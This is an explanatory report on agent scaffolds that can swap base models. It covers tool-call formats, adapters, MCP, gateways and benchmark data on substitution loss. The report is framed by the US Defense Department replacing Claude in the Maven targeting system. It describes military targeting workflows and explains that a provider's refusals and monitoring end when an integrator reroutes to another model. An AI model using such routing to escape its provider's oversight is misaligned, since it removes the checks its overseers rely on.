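# Model-agnostic agent scaffolds and the replacement of base models in weapons-adjacent systems

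## What an agent scaffold is and what makes a system weapons-adjacent

An agent scaffold, which many engineers call a harness, is the code around a large language model that lets it carry out tasks such as searching a database or editing a file. The trained model is the base model, and the company that makes it and sells access is the provider. Scaffolds are often model-agnostic, meaning the base model can be changed without rewriting the rest. Armed forces now use such software for intelligence and planning. In 2026 the US Department of Defense disagreed with the provider Anthropic over terms of use and moved its flagship targeting software from Anthropic's model, Claude, to other companies' models.

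### What the model does and what the scaffold does

A base model takes in tokens, which are integers that stand for words or pieces of words, and returns only more tokens. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the steps in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent: software converts the prompt into tokens, the model produces new tokens one after another, and software converts those back into text. The model cannot open a file or query a database by itself, so another program has to do that when a task requires it. The model also retains nothing from one request to the next.

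Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a survey of agent design, write this as A = ⟨M, H⟩, where A is the agent, M the model and H the harness. They divide H into six parts:

- an observation interface, which turns logs, screenshots or retrieved passages into something the model can use
- a context manager, which selects what goes into each prompt
- a control loop, which schedules the steps and decides when to stop
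- an action interface, which maps the model's output to operations a computer can run
- a store for history and finished work
- a verification and governance layer, which holds the tests, permission gates and audit records

M can also be a set of several models, in which case the control loop must pick one for each step. Guo and colleagues argue that performance is a property of the model and harness together, so a different M in the same H may do better or worse, even though the notation makes M look easy to swap.

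Suppose a vehicle depot keeps its maintenance reports as free text and its stock levels in a parts database. Each morning a supervisor wants a one-page summary of which repairs are waiting for which parts. The scaffold builds a prompt from standing instructions, a list of the available tools and their arguments, the new reports, and the supervisor's request, then sends it to the base model. The model might reply with a tool call, a piece of structured text that names the stock-query tool and gives a part number. The scaffold runs the query, adds the result to the end of the prompt, and sends the whole prompt again. It repeats this loop until a reply contains only a draft summary and no tool call, then shows the summary to the supervisor.

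A tool call is only a proposal. Guo and colleagues stress that the harness has to validate and dispatch it, and can reject it. If the model calls a tool for ordering parts and the depot's scaffold has no such tool, no parts get ordered. What an agent can do therefore depends heavily on code and permissions outside the model.

The scaffold also keeps the agent's memory. Codex sends the full history with every request, and Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn. The prompt may then outgrow the context window, the largest number of tokens the model can handle at once, so the scaffold replaces the history with a shorter version when it gets too long. Most of this record is ordinary text that any model could read, but Codex also carries forward the model's earlier reasoning and the shortened histories in an encrypted form meant for OpenAI's servers. A rival's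 model that took over halfway through a job could use the depot's reports and query results, but not the encrypted items.

### The layers, and who controls them

A working system contains more than a loop. The table shows the usual layers for the depot agent and how control of them is usually divided among the provider, the integrator (the company that builds the software around the model) and the organisation that uses the system.

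| Layer | In the depot agent | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Data connections | Links to the report archive and the parts database | The integrator builds them; the user owns the data |
| Tools | Stock query, document search | Integrator |
| Permissions | Read access to stock, no power to order | The user sets them; the integrator's code enforces them |
| Scaffold | Prompts, loop, memory, stopping rule | Integrator |
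| User screens | The page where the supervisor corrects the draft | Integrator |
| Base model | The language model | Provider |
| Hosting | The machines that run the model | Provider, cloud company or user |

The integration layer is everything in the table except the base model and its hosting. In practice, one organization can fill more than one role. OpenAI provides the models behind Codex and also builds the scaffold, and a large user may write its own tools.

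The integration layer accounts for a good part of what people get out of a model. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), an anonymous US official said that 20 minutes of work with Claude on a home computer would take four hours on government systems. The official blamed missing connections rather than the quality of the models, saying that GenAI.mil, the military's unclassified AI platform, had no programming interface, no way to build agents and no link to an inbox. This is one person's estimate, and it compares different models as well as different software. Access also seems to have varied, because the platform's task force was teaching sailors in Hawaii to build agents that July.

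### How the scaffold reaches a model

Providers of closed models keep the trained parameters private and usually sell access over a network. The depot's scaffold would send its prompt to the provider's servers and get a reply. This lets the provider log requests, block some of them, change the model or close the account. The provider may also control part of the prompt. In Codex, the scaffold supplies the instructions and the list of tools, but OpenAI's server controls the content of the system message, which has the highest priority.

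Software on a classified network can't simply call a company's public servers. A closed model can still run there if the provider and its partners install it on machines inside the network and it passes accreditation, the formal security approval required for software on government networks. Few models had done so by early 2026. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, Anthropic was the first frontier AI company to deploy models on classified networks. It did so through a partnership that the software company Palantir announced in November 2024. Palantir's commercial customers, meanwhile, could choose from a catalogue of models. When a model is hosted inside a closed network, the provider still owns the parameters but generally can't see requests live, so it has to rely more on the contract and on its control over new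 versions.

The maker of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, and anyone with suitable hardware can download and run them. The depot could run such a model on a server in its own building, and no provider could then cut off its access. The depot would have to find the computing power itself, which is a real obstacle for a military user. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports a talk in which James Mazol, the deputy undersecretary of defense for research and engineering, called computing power one of the department's biggest challenges. Mazol was particularly worried about secure computing, because the department cannot train a model on classified data in a commercial data centre.

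### Maven Smart System

A weapons-adjacent system is software that informs military planning, intelligence or targeting but does not itself fire a weapon. The term describes a whole system and its use, because the same base model could run in both the depot agent and a targeting tool, with only the data, tools and users differing.

The best-documented case is Maven Smart System. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Google was an early partner and withdrew in 2018 after employees protested. Palantir stepped in and is now the prime software integrator. "Maven" on its own can also mean the wider programme, which includes separate work on automated target recognition.

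The system gathers intelligence feeds onto a single map. CSIS, drawing on a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, reports that the version US Central Command used in 2024 had 179 data sources. Computer-vision models, which are not language models, search satellite and drone imagery and mark possible targets with yellow boxes. In the same program, a user can select one, compare the aircraft or other assets that could strike it by time, distance and fuel, order the strike, and watch the result. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) summarizes this as generating targets, matching munitions to them and assessing the damage.

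Its use grew quickly during the war with Iran, which began in February 2026. Mazol put the number of users at about 50,000 in January and over 100,000 by September. At the same conference Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, credited Maven with helping the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. Stanley also wanted to connect supply-chain and logistics work to the department's data, which is similar to what the depot agent does. Stanley's office had taken over Maven that spring. *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reported that by November the office had a new name, abbreviated SIO.

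A program from which a user can order a strike is close to the edge of the definition of weapons-adjacent. It stays on the adjacent side because a person gives the order and a separate weapon carries it out. Defense One notes that department policy still requires humans to select all targets. Even so, bad information in such software can do great damage. A US missile hit a girls' school in Minab, Iran, and killed 175 people by Defense One's count. The Pentagon's preliminary investigation found that the building had once belonged to a neighbouring military base and that a fence had separated the two since sometime between 2013 and 2016. The Defense Intelligence Agency apparently missed the change. Defense One's explanation is that Maven moved targets along faster than people could validate them. On this account, the causes were old data and hurried checking, neither of which depends on a language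 model.

### Where the language model sits

Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, said in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, published in March 2026, that Claude sat "on top" of existing software and appeared only in certain tightly controlled places. She said it worked more like a chatbot than like an agent with freedom to act. By her account, it was not connected to "effectors", so it could not set off a weapon or anything else in the physical world.

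Defense One reached a similar view and called Claude an add-on. The parts of Maven that combine data and assess damage are older than large language models, and Palantir's platform offered other AI models before Claude became available on the classified networks. The article, citing Shashank Joshi of The Economist, says Claude helps coordinate the other modules and simplifies the operator's job but does not directly recommend targets.

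Newspaper reports from the same weeks are harder to reconcile with this. The Decoder, relaying the Washington Post, wrote that the system had suggested hundreds of targets, issued precise coordinates and ranked the targets by importance. The News' *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026), which carried the Post's report, reported that Claude was in daily use across most parts of the military. But these passages attribute the targets to Maven with Claude inside it. Maven has other components that generate targets, and the reports do not establish which component produced the lists.

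The CSIS analysis, published after Kahn's interview, gives more detail. Maven uses language models through a layer called the Artificial Intelligence Platform (AIP). Palantir's documentation lists a tool for working with uploaded documents, another for building functions without writing code, and Maven Agent Studio, which supplies assistants with an organisation's information and tools. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told Manson that language models could help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and develop courses of action. An unnamed official at the agency said language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. In a Palantir demonstration from March 2026, an AIP agent received detections from drone sensors and recommended next steps. Documentation and demonstrations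 show what a product offers but give little evidence of how units used it in Iran.

Kahn's point about effectors still holds, because none of these accounts describes a language model releasing a weapon. "More like a chatbot" is less accurate now that Palantir offers tools for building agents inside Maven. Describing the model as only summarising probably understates its role too. A model that proposes courses of action can influence a decision about a strike, and the person deciding may be able to order the strike from the same program.

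Maven also kept using language models after it stopped using Claude. In September 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told Vincent and other reporters that all the Maven work had moved off Claude months earlier, and that its users now had OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. If an integrator can replace the language model, a provider's refusal or a government's ban may change what such a system can do, or only whose model it uses. Does a control on one model matter, then, and how quickly can a replacement be working?

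## How orchestration code is pointed at a different model

Repointing a scaffold means changing which base model it sends requests to. How soon the replacement can start work depends first on how much code has to change. Sometimes an engineer only has to edit three settings, but in other cases the integrator has to write a translator or rebuild part of the scaffold.

### What goes out and what comes back

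To get the morning summary, the depot's scaffold sends a structured message to the model's application programming interface (API), the network address and message format that a provider offers to other programs. The message is usually in JSON, a text format built from named fields. It contains the model's name, the instructions, the message history, the tool list, and settings such as the maximum length of the reply.

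Each tool description has a name, a plain-language explanation and a schema that lists the arguments and their types. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* suggests offering fewer than 20 tools at the start of a turn, because models choose more accurately from a short list. OpenAI inserts the descriptions into the system message in a syntax the model was trained on. According to Anthropic's *Choosing a model*, Anthropic similarly builds a special system prompt from the tool descriptions. Each model therefore has its own format for tool descriptions and calls, but the provider's server handles it, so developers see only the published format.

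The reply contains text, tool calls or both. OpenAI's reasoning models also return reasoning items, which the scaffold has to send back along with the tool results.

### One tool call in two formats

Suppose the model needs the stock level of part 4471. In the format of OpenAI's Responses API, its reply would include this item:

```json
{"type": "function_call",
 "call_id": "call_7",
 "name": "query_stock",
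 "arguments": "{\"part_number\": \"4471\"}"}
```

Under the rules in Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, the same call from Claude would look like this:

```json
{"type": "tool_use",
 "id": "call_7",
 "name": "query_stock",
 "input": {"part_number": "4471"}}
```

Both name the same tool and the same part, but their field names and argument formats differ. OpenAI sends the arguments as a text string that the scaffold has to decode, while Anthropic sends them as an object that the scaffold can read directly.

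If the depot's scaffold is written for OpenAI's format and the depot switches to Claude, an adapter can translate between them. In outgoing requests, the adapter moves each tool's schema from `parameters` to `input_schema`. When Claude's tool call arrives, the adapter changes its type, copies `id` into `call_id` and converts the `input` object to a string. The scaffold runs the query as before and returns "3 in stock" in an item of type `function_call_output`.

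For Anthropic's API, the adapter then has to put that result in a `tool_result` block inside a message with the user role. If any text, such as "Here are the results", comes before the result in that message, the API rejects the whole request with a 400 (malformed request) error, even if every field name is correct.

A single provider can have more than one format. OpenAI's older format, Chat Completions, nests tool calls differently from its Responses API and returns results under a separate "tool" role. GPT-6 Astra can call tools only through the Responses API, so a customer upgrading from an earlier OpenAI model may have to do much the same work as one changing providers.

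### Settings, adapters and rewrites

If the new model accepts the format the scaffold already uses, an engineer switches to it by changing the address, access key and model name. *Function calling*, from T-Systems, a German IT company that hosts models, has sample code that asks GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, about the weather in Hamburg. T-Systems' *Function Calling* asks OpenAI's GPT-4.1 the same question with code that differs only in the model name. The sample outputs are also identical, but T-Systems labels the GLM output as illustrative, so the examples show that the formats match but not that the models perform equally well.

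Other hosts have adopted OpenAI's newer format. Oracle's *Function Tools in OCI Generative AI* describes its tools as OpenAI-compatible, and Oracle supplies code that uses the format to call the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. Anthropic's format has also spread. According to *Use custom LLM providers in Claude Code*, a developer's personal note, the makers of Kimi, DeepSeek, Qwen and GLM all publish instructions for using their models with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The note also gives an address where Kimi's maker, Moonshot, accepts requests in Anthropic's format. Companies have an obvious reason to accept a rival's format, because it makes switching easier for the rival's customers.

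When the request and reply formats differ, someone writes an adapter. *Configure a generic large language model (LLM) connector*, from the business-software company ServiceNow, has customers write "transformer scripts" that convert a custom model's requests and replies, and provides commented code to start from. *How-to guide*, from the automation-software company UiPath, starts with a connector for OpenAI models on Microsoft's Azure cloud and adapts its code for preparing requests to a model from the French company Mistral.

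An adapter does not help if the scaffold relies on work that the old provider did on its own machines. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* separates client tools, which run in the customer's application, from server tools such as web search and code execution, which Anthropic runs. OpenAI's *Create a model response* describes OpenAI's built-in web and file search. If the depot had used a provider's file search to look through its maintenance reports, the integrator would have to build or buy another search tool before moving to a model without one.

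The same problem can arise with memory. Oracle recommends letting its API keep the conversation, so that each new request only has to refer to the previous reply. A scaffold that does this and saves no copy may have little history to give a replacement model. Customers can instead collect the full history themselves and send it with every request, as Codex does. This uses more network traffic but leaves them with a record to give the next model.

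### A shared format for tools

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) standardises the connection between a scaffold and its tools. Anthropic introduced it in 2024 (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). An integrator wraps the depot's parts database in a small program called an MCP server. The scaffold sends the server a `tools/list` request, and under the current specification (Model Context Protocol, 2026) the server returns each tool's name, description and input schema. The scaffold copies these into its request to the model. If the model calls `query_stock`, the scaffold sends the server a `tools/call` request and passes the result back to the model.

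The parts database therefore needs no information about whose model made the request. MCP does not cover the connection between the scaffold and the model, so the scaffold still has to put the tool's schema into `parameters` or `input_schema` and convert the model's tool call into a `tools/call` request. MCP saves the most work when an organisation has several scaffolds. With 20 tools and 4 scaffolds, engineers need 20 servers and 4 clients instead of 80 separate connections, one for each pair. They can also keep the servers when they change scaffolds.

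The version released on 28 July 2026 makes the tool side more independent. According to the project's announcement, Model Context Protocol (2026), it drops sessions, so each request carries everything the server needs to answer it. A tool that needs to keep information between calls can issue a handle, a short identifier that the model can see and pass back as an argument. Because the handle is in the ordinary message history, a replacement model could read it and continue using it. The maintainers also deprecated Sampling, a feature that lets a tool server request text from the scaffold's model, but it will keep working for at least a year.

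The project reports nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main development kits, and managers at Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft endorsed the release. Automated systems download such kits repeatedly, so the figure is a better indication of how standard the protocol has become than of how many organisations use it.

### Gateways and local servers

A gateway is a server that receives every request from the scaffolds and forwards it to a model. Intel's *Accessing Models* describes a setup in which all requests go to the same address and the model field of each request selects which model answers. Databricks puts its hosted models behind one address in the same way.

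Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code lists the benefits of a gateway for an organisation. The provider's key stays on the server, administrators can set budgets and see who used what, and the gateway logs every request. Administrators can also change the provider in one place, without touching developers' machines, if the gateway offers the same format for every provider.

Anthropic does not provide customer support for routing Claude Code to other companies' models, but the software cannot enforce this limit. According to Anthropic's *Claude Code gateway compatibility guide*, Claude Code treats a gateway as the Claude API and cannot detect where the gateway sends requests next. *Claude Code Integration*, from the gateway seller LLM Gateway, explains how to run Claude Code with DeepSeek V4 Flash by setting an address, a key and a model name. From version 2.1.285, a customer's administrators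 can make Claude Code refuse any address except an approved gateway.

A scaffold can't send a request to a file of parameters, so an open-weight model also needs an inference server, which loads the parameters onto suitable hardware and answers requests over the network. Two widely used servers, vLLM and Ollama, offer an API in a commercial provider's format by default, as Palantir's *Models backed by compute modules* notes. GitLab, which makes software for programming teams, likewise treats vLLM as an OpenAI-compatible platform.

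*Connect to your own LLM using vLLM (air-gapped environments)*, a guide from the search software company Elastic, shows how ordinary this has become. On a network cut off from the internet, the operator starts a vLLM server, picks "OpenAI" from a list of services and enters the local server's address. The "OpenAI" option only sets the request format, so no request goes to OpenAI. The depot could connect a model in its own building this way, and its scaffold would send the same kinds of messages as before.

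### DCAS: other models inside Claude Code

For *DCAS*, Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026) had to run open-weight models in Claude Code, a closed-source scaffold that Anthropic designed for its own models and tied tightly to them. They were studying why models that developers had trained on records from one coding scaffold, OpenHands, did worse in others, so they needed to run the same model in several scaffolds.

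Decoupling CLI Agent Scaffolding describes a solution that works entirely on network traffic. (CLI stands for command-line interface, the text window in which programmers type commands.) Claude Code sends its request as usual, and an interception layer converts it to the chosen model's format and forwards it. The layer then converts the reply into the format Claude Code expects. Claude Code's prompts, tools and control loop stay as Anthropic wrote them.

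The researchers built on an open-source program by a developer named McMillan, which could already intercept a scaffold's traffic to test several models. They added a separate planning stage, structured logs and support for more scaffolds. They kept Claude Code at version 2.0.76 so that updates would not affect the comparison, and used a newer version, 2.1.73, only to test whether the results carried over.

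In one part of the study, the researchers ran the open-weight model GLM-4.7 inside Claude Code on tasks from a collection of about 5,000 software problems reported on GitHub. GLM-4.7 wrote a plan and then tried to fix the problem by following it, while a tool called claude-trace recorded all the traffic between Claude Code and the model. The researchers kept only the 576 runs that ended in a verified fix and used these records to train other models.

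Researchers have also split single tasks between models. A stronger model, such as Claude Opus 4.5 or the open-weight Qwen3-Coder-480B, wrote a repair plan, and a weaker one carried it out in the same scaffold. Orchestration code can therefore switch models partway through a job, as long as the first model leaves its work in plain text that the second can read.

The 576 fixes are good evidence that GLM-4.7 could follow Claude Code's prompts and operate its tools through a translator. Thangarajah and colleagues discarded the failed runs, so the fixes don't show how often it succeeded. Software repairs are unusually easy to check, since a test either passes or fails. A planning or intelligence tool seldom has such a test, so a poor replacement model could go unnoticed for longer.

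### How integrators offer a choice of model

Most people who use an integrated system never see an address or a key, because the integrator makes the connections and offers a menu of models. Palantir's *Getting started* explains that the builder of an assistant in AIP Chatbot Studio picks a model from a dropdown list and fills in the instructions, tools and background data separately. The guide's sample instructions are for a maintenance team's assistant, much like the depot's. To change its model, the builder would choose another entry, try questions in the test panel and publish the new version. Palantir's *Function interfaces* describes a similar choice in AIP Logic, its tool for building functions without code.

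Palantir calls AIP model-agnostic, and in November 2026 it listed models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI, Meta and NVIDIA, and Chinese open-weight models. Each customer sees a shorter list, which depends on its region, the terms it has accepted and its administrators' choices. For government customers, the list also depends on the impact level, a US grade for how sensitive the data a cloud service holds may be. Palantir offered OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, xAI's Grok 4.6 and two of Google's Gemini 4 models at levels 2, 4 and 5.

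A model's availability also depends on who hosts it. Google's open-weight Gemma 4 models are not available to the Defense Department at levels 4 and 5 when Amazon hosts them. Levels up to 5 cover unclassified data. Secret data requires level 6, which Palantir's public table omits. The table shows that the department could choose among several providers in Palantir's software, but not which models Maven's users could select on classified networks.

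Palantir marks the Grok and Gemini 4 models as experimental, a label every model carries when it is first added to AIP. According to Palantir's *Model Catalog*, an experimental model's API may change, and AIP applications may not fully support its behaviour.

Customers can also add models that Palantir does not supply. Palantir's *Bring your own model to AIP* describes a system, new in March 2026, that lets an administrator register either an outside provider's API or a model server on the customer's own hardware, which may be cut off from other networks. The administrator declares whether the model supports reasoning, structured output and tool calls. The administrator also sets limits on its use and decides who may use it and what data it may receive. The model then appears in the same menu as the others.

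If the model's format doesn't match, the customer can run an adapter inside Palantir's platform. The adapter can also remove sensitive data before a request goes to an outside provider, or spread requests over several providers behind a single menu entry. Other software can also reach Palantir's models by sending requests in the formats of Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI or Google, though support for the last two is still in testing. Palantir applies the same data rules and usage tracking to all these requests.

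Palantir still recommends the models it supplies in most cases. A few built-in assistants do not accept registered models, because the company tuned those assistants through tests on the models it supplies and can't vouch for unfamiliar ones. Palantir has itself been adding open-weight models for closed networks. NVIDIA's *Open Models, Closed Environments* reported in June 2026 that Palantir was bringing NVIDIA's Nemotron models to isolated government systems.

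UiPath is stricter about which models customers can use. A customer that replaces UiPath's subscription with its own must use the same model family and version that the product already supports. According to UiPath's *Configuring LLMs*, any other model must meet compatibility criteria and pass a series of tests.

### Where repointing breaks

A model-agnostic scaffold can still fail with a particular model, most obviously when it can't parse the model's tool calls. Thangarajah and colleagues ran SWE-Lego-Qwen3-32B in OpenCode, an open-source coding scaffold that accepts models from many providers. The model wrote its tool calls in a form that OpenCode's parser did not recognise, and most runs contained no usable action. The same model worked far better in OpenHands and Claude Code.

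The scaffold decides when to shorten the conversation history, and it may have the wrong context limit for a new model. In the DCAS study, the context lengths of two models conflicted with a limit hard-coded in Claude Code, and every request failed until the researchers adjusted the models' context settings. More recent versions of Claude Code default to a window of one million tokens for any unrecognised model name. An administrator who connects a model with a smaller window has to enter the real figure, or the history may outgrow the window before Claude Code shortens it.

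Some models can't handle certain kinds of input or output. If the depot's scaffold sends photographs of damaged parts, a text-only model can't use them. This gap has narrowed. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes an open-weight model that accepts images and has a context window of one million tokens, though DeepSeek concedes that the largest closed systems are still ahead on image tasks.

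The version of Grok 4.6 that Palantir offers to government customers does not support structured output, a guarantee that a reply will follow a given JSON schema. OpenAI uses this feature to make tool arguments follow their schema reliably, and without it the arguments may not match. An integrator switching to a model without this feature would need code that checks each reply and retries the request if a field is missing.

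A request can also fail because of minor settings. In *What models are supported with LLM proxies?*, a thread on Palantir's forum, a user got a set of tests to pass after removing a limit on reply length and the temperature setting, which controls how random the output is. The limit was too low for reasoning models, and those models did not accept the temperature setting.

Claude Code now recovers from some of these rejections automatically. If a server refuses certain newer fields, Claude Code resends the request without them and leaves them out of later requests. It detects most of these cases by the wording of the error message, so a gateway that rewrites error messages can break the recovery.

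Silent failures are harder to find, because an engineer who checks only that the new model answers would miss them. If a gateway drops the markers that let a provider reuse the unchanged part of a prompt, the replies look normal, but the customer pays full price for the whole history on every turn. Some optional features also switch off when their header is missing.

### What stays in place

The depot's archive, its parts database and the tools that query it stay in place. The new model can read the database because the scaffold can, and it still has no tool for ordering parts. The same holds on Palantir's platform. Palantir's *AIP Chatbot Studio* explains that the platform's security controls limit what a model can reach. Users need access to both the model and the data behind an assistant, and changing the model does not give them any new data.

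Palantir separately restricts which data may go to a model, using labels called Markings. An administrator can give one model its own policy, which completely replaces the organisation's general policy, even if the new one allows any data. If an administrator registers a new model carelessly, it could therefore receive data that the general policy kept from the old model, even though no user's permissions had changed.

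Logging continues after the model is replaced if the customer or integrator keeps the logs. A gateway records requests to every model it serves, and claude-trace recorded GLM-4.7's work in Claude Code just as it would have recorded Claude's. The old provider's records and any monitoring it did end when it stops receiving requests.

In Guo and colleagues' notation, the model (M) has changed and the orchestration code (H) has stayed nearly the same, apart from an adapter and a few settings. Integrators do not assume from this that the agent will behave as before. ServiceNow's *Select the LLM for AI agents and agentic workflows* states that an administrator can change the model for all of a company's agents at once, but that the company must then test every agent it has already built.

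## How much performance and conduct survive a change of model

An integrator that retests its agents after changing the base model needs a number for what the change cost. Substitution loss is the fall in a system's performance when one base model replaces another. Let B(M, H) be the score of model M in scaffold H on a fixed set of tasks. If an engineer repoints the scaffold and changes nothing else, the loss is

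B(old, H) − B(new, H)

The integrator can then rewrite the prompts, shorten the tool list or move to a scaffold that suits the new model better. If H′ is any scaffold it could adapt or adopt, the loss after this work is

B(old, H) − max B(new, H′)

where the maximum runs over all the choices of H′. Leaving the scaffold alone is one of those choices, so the second loss can never be larger than the first. Either can be negative, which means that the replacement does better than the old model did.

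Suppose the depot's supervisor accepts the morning summary on 90 days out of 100 with the old model and on 80 with the new one, a loss of 10 points. If the integrator rewrites the instructions and the supervisor then accepts 86 summaries out of 100, the loss after adaptation is 4 points. Users face something like the 10-point loss on the day of a forced switch, and the 4-point loss once engineers have had time to work on it.

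### Replacing Opus 4.8 in four scaffolds

*PolyWorkBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports enough scores to calculate both figures. It tests eight models in each of four scaffolds on 67 workplace tasks in ten languages. The manufacturing tasks include maintenance and supply-chain analysis, which resemble the depot's work. Scripts check the files the agent produces and score them from 0 to 1, with partial credit.

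In Claude Code, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.923, its predecessor Opus 4.7 scored 0.797, and the open-weight GLM-5.1 scored 0.785. Replacing Opus 4.8 with GLM-5.1 and changing nothing else therefore lowers the score by 0.138, or 15%. Going back one version to Opus 4.7 lowers it by 0.126, so switching to another provider's open-weight model reduces the score only slightly more than using Anthropic's previous version.

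Moving to a different scaffold recovers little of the lost performance. GLM-5.1 and Opus 4.7 both had their best scores in Hermes, an open-source scaffold, at 0.790 and 0.800, which leaves losses of 0.133 and 0.123. The newer GLM-5.2 is a better replacement, losing 0.068 in Claude Code and 0.036 if the integrator also moves to Codex. These figures probably overstate the loss after adaptation, because a team that tuned a scaffold for the new model could do better than the best of four ready-made ones.

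The table gives the loss from replacing Opus 4.8 without changing the scaffold. A negative number is a gain.

| Replacement | Claude Code | OpenClaw | Hermes | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 0.126 | 0.069 | 0.005 | 0.086 |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.138 | −0.005 | 0.015 | −0.083 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.068 | −0.075 | −0.018 | −0.189 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.108 | −0.016 | −0.032 | −0.110 |

Replacing Opus 4.8 with GLM-5.1 lowers performance substantially in Claude Code, makes almost no difference in OpenClaw and improves performance in Codex. GLM-5.1 scores nearly the same in all three, but Opus 4.8 scores far higher in Claude Code, its maker's own scaffold, than in OpenAI's Codex. The performance lost in a substitution therefore depends on the scaffold as well as the two models, and cannot be inferred from a ranking of models.

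The smallest differences in score are not meaningful. The main score for each pair is the best of three runs, which favors pairs with erratic results, and some figures in the paper's text don't match its table.

The drop in a particular language can also be much larger or smaller than the average. When Opus 4.7 replaces Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, the score drops by 0.04 on tasks in Chinese and 0.06 in French, but by 0.27 in Russian and 0.30 in Spanish. These numbers are rough because some languages have only a few tasks. Still, a unit that mostly reads Russian documents could see a drop twice as large as the overall one.

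### Whether the model or the scaffold matters more

If scores depend mostly on the scaffold, an integrator that keeps its scaffold should lose little by changing models. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, argue that this is often the case for long tasks and models of similar ability. Their test splits the variation in scores into three parts:

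Var(B) = Var_M(E_H[B]) + Var_H(E_M[B]) + interaction

The variance in scores due to the model is the variance of the models' average scores, with each average taken over all the scaffolds. The variance due to the scaffold is calculated the same way, from each scaffold's average over all the models. The interaction is the remaining variance, and it is large when particular models suit particular scaffolds.

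The researchers ran three models in three scaffolds on 100 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real GitHub issues with tests that check each fix. The minimal scaffold kept the whole history in the prompt and never retried a failed tool call. The improved scaffold compressed the history, offered fewer tools and retried failed calls. The full scaffold also made the model check its work at every step, detected repeated actions and could return to an earlier state. The scores are percentages of problems solved, averaged over two runs.

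| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

Zhang and colleagues found that the variance of a model's three scores across scaffolds averaged 18.48 squared percentage points, 7.8 times the average variance among the three models within a scaffold (2.37). Changing the scaffold changed a model's score by 8.5 to 13 percentage points, while changing the model within a scaffold changed the score by 2.5 to 5.

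Both averages include the interaction. Applying the formula itself to the table gives about 16.7 for the scaffold, 0.6 for the model and 1.8 for the interaction, so the ratio of scaffold to model is nearly 30. The headline ratio can be 7.8 or nearly 30 depending on whether the interaction is counted separately, which is one reason not to rely on it.

The study's design is a bigger reason. Zhang and colleagues picked these models because they were almost level on a coding leaderboard, with 45.4, 45.3 and 44.6, and built the scaffolds to differ. That made the scaffold likely to matter more than the model. Leaving out the minimal scaffold, which lacks things that most finished products have, lowers the ratio from 7.8 to about 3.3. The researchers do limit their thesis to comparable frontier models, and they don't present 7.8 as a universal figure.

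The sample is also small, at 100 problems. Each problem is worth one point, so the gaps between models amount to two to five problems. Repeat runs agreed to within one point. The researchers also found that two models swapped places when the scaffold changed in six of nine comparisons, but three of those six swaps depend on a lead of half a point, which is one problem in one of the two runs.

PolyWorkBench is a useful check because its models were further apart in ability and all four of its scaffolds were finished products. On a 100-point scale, the same calculation gives an average scaffold variance of 21.6 and an average model variance of 31.8, so the model matters more. Under the three-part formula, the model accounts for 44% of the variation, the scaffold for 18% and their interaction for 38%. This is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' thesis, which covers only models of similar ability.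 But it means an integrator forced to accept a clearly weaker model can't count on a good scaffold to make up the difference.

The interaction between model and scaffold accounts for 38% of the variation in scores, so an integrator has to run a replacement model in its own software to find out how performance will change. If the interaction were near zero, the integrator could estimate the change by subtracting one model's average score from the other's.

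The choice of scaffold affected GLM-5.1 quite differently in the two experiments. Its four PolyWorkBench scores are within 0.009 of each other, and Li and colleagues call it remarkably insensitive to the scaffold. In the three-by-three experiment, its score moved by 13 points, more than either of the other models' scores. This is probably because the PolyWorkBench scaffolds all do the basic jobs well enough for GLM-5.1 and the minimal scaffold does not, though the tasks also differ. A model whose scores barely change across several good scaffolds may still do badly in a poor one.

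### Signs of tight coupling

The main evidence for expecting large losses is that some models did well in one scaffold and badly in another. Thangarajah and colleagues, whose translator let them run other companies' models in Claude Code, tested six open-weight models in four scaffolds on all 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified. Developers had made four of the models by training the other two further on records of agents fixing software. One of the scaffolds, mini-swe-agent, is about 100 lines of code and lets the model act only by typing commands.

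| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-swe-agent | Fall from best to worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (base) | 29.0 | 23.2 | 18.4 | 8.0 | 72% |
| SWE-Lego-Qwen3-32B | 52.6 | 44.2 | 8.4 | 37.6 | 84% |
| SERA-32B | 54.2 | 33.4 | 35.8 | 26.4 | 51% |
| Qwen3-32B-Nex-N1 | 50.5 | 50.8 | 26.2 | 15.6 | 69% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (base) | 25.2 | 26.8 | 27.6 | 14.0 | 49% |
| Nebius-SWE-Rebench-30B | 49.7 | 46.0 | 35.8 | 20.4 | 59% |

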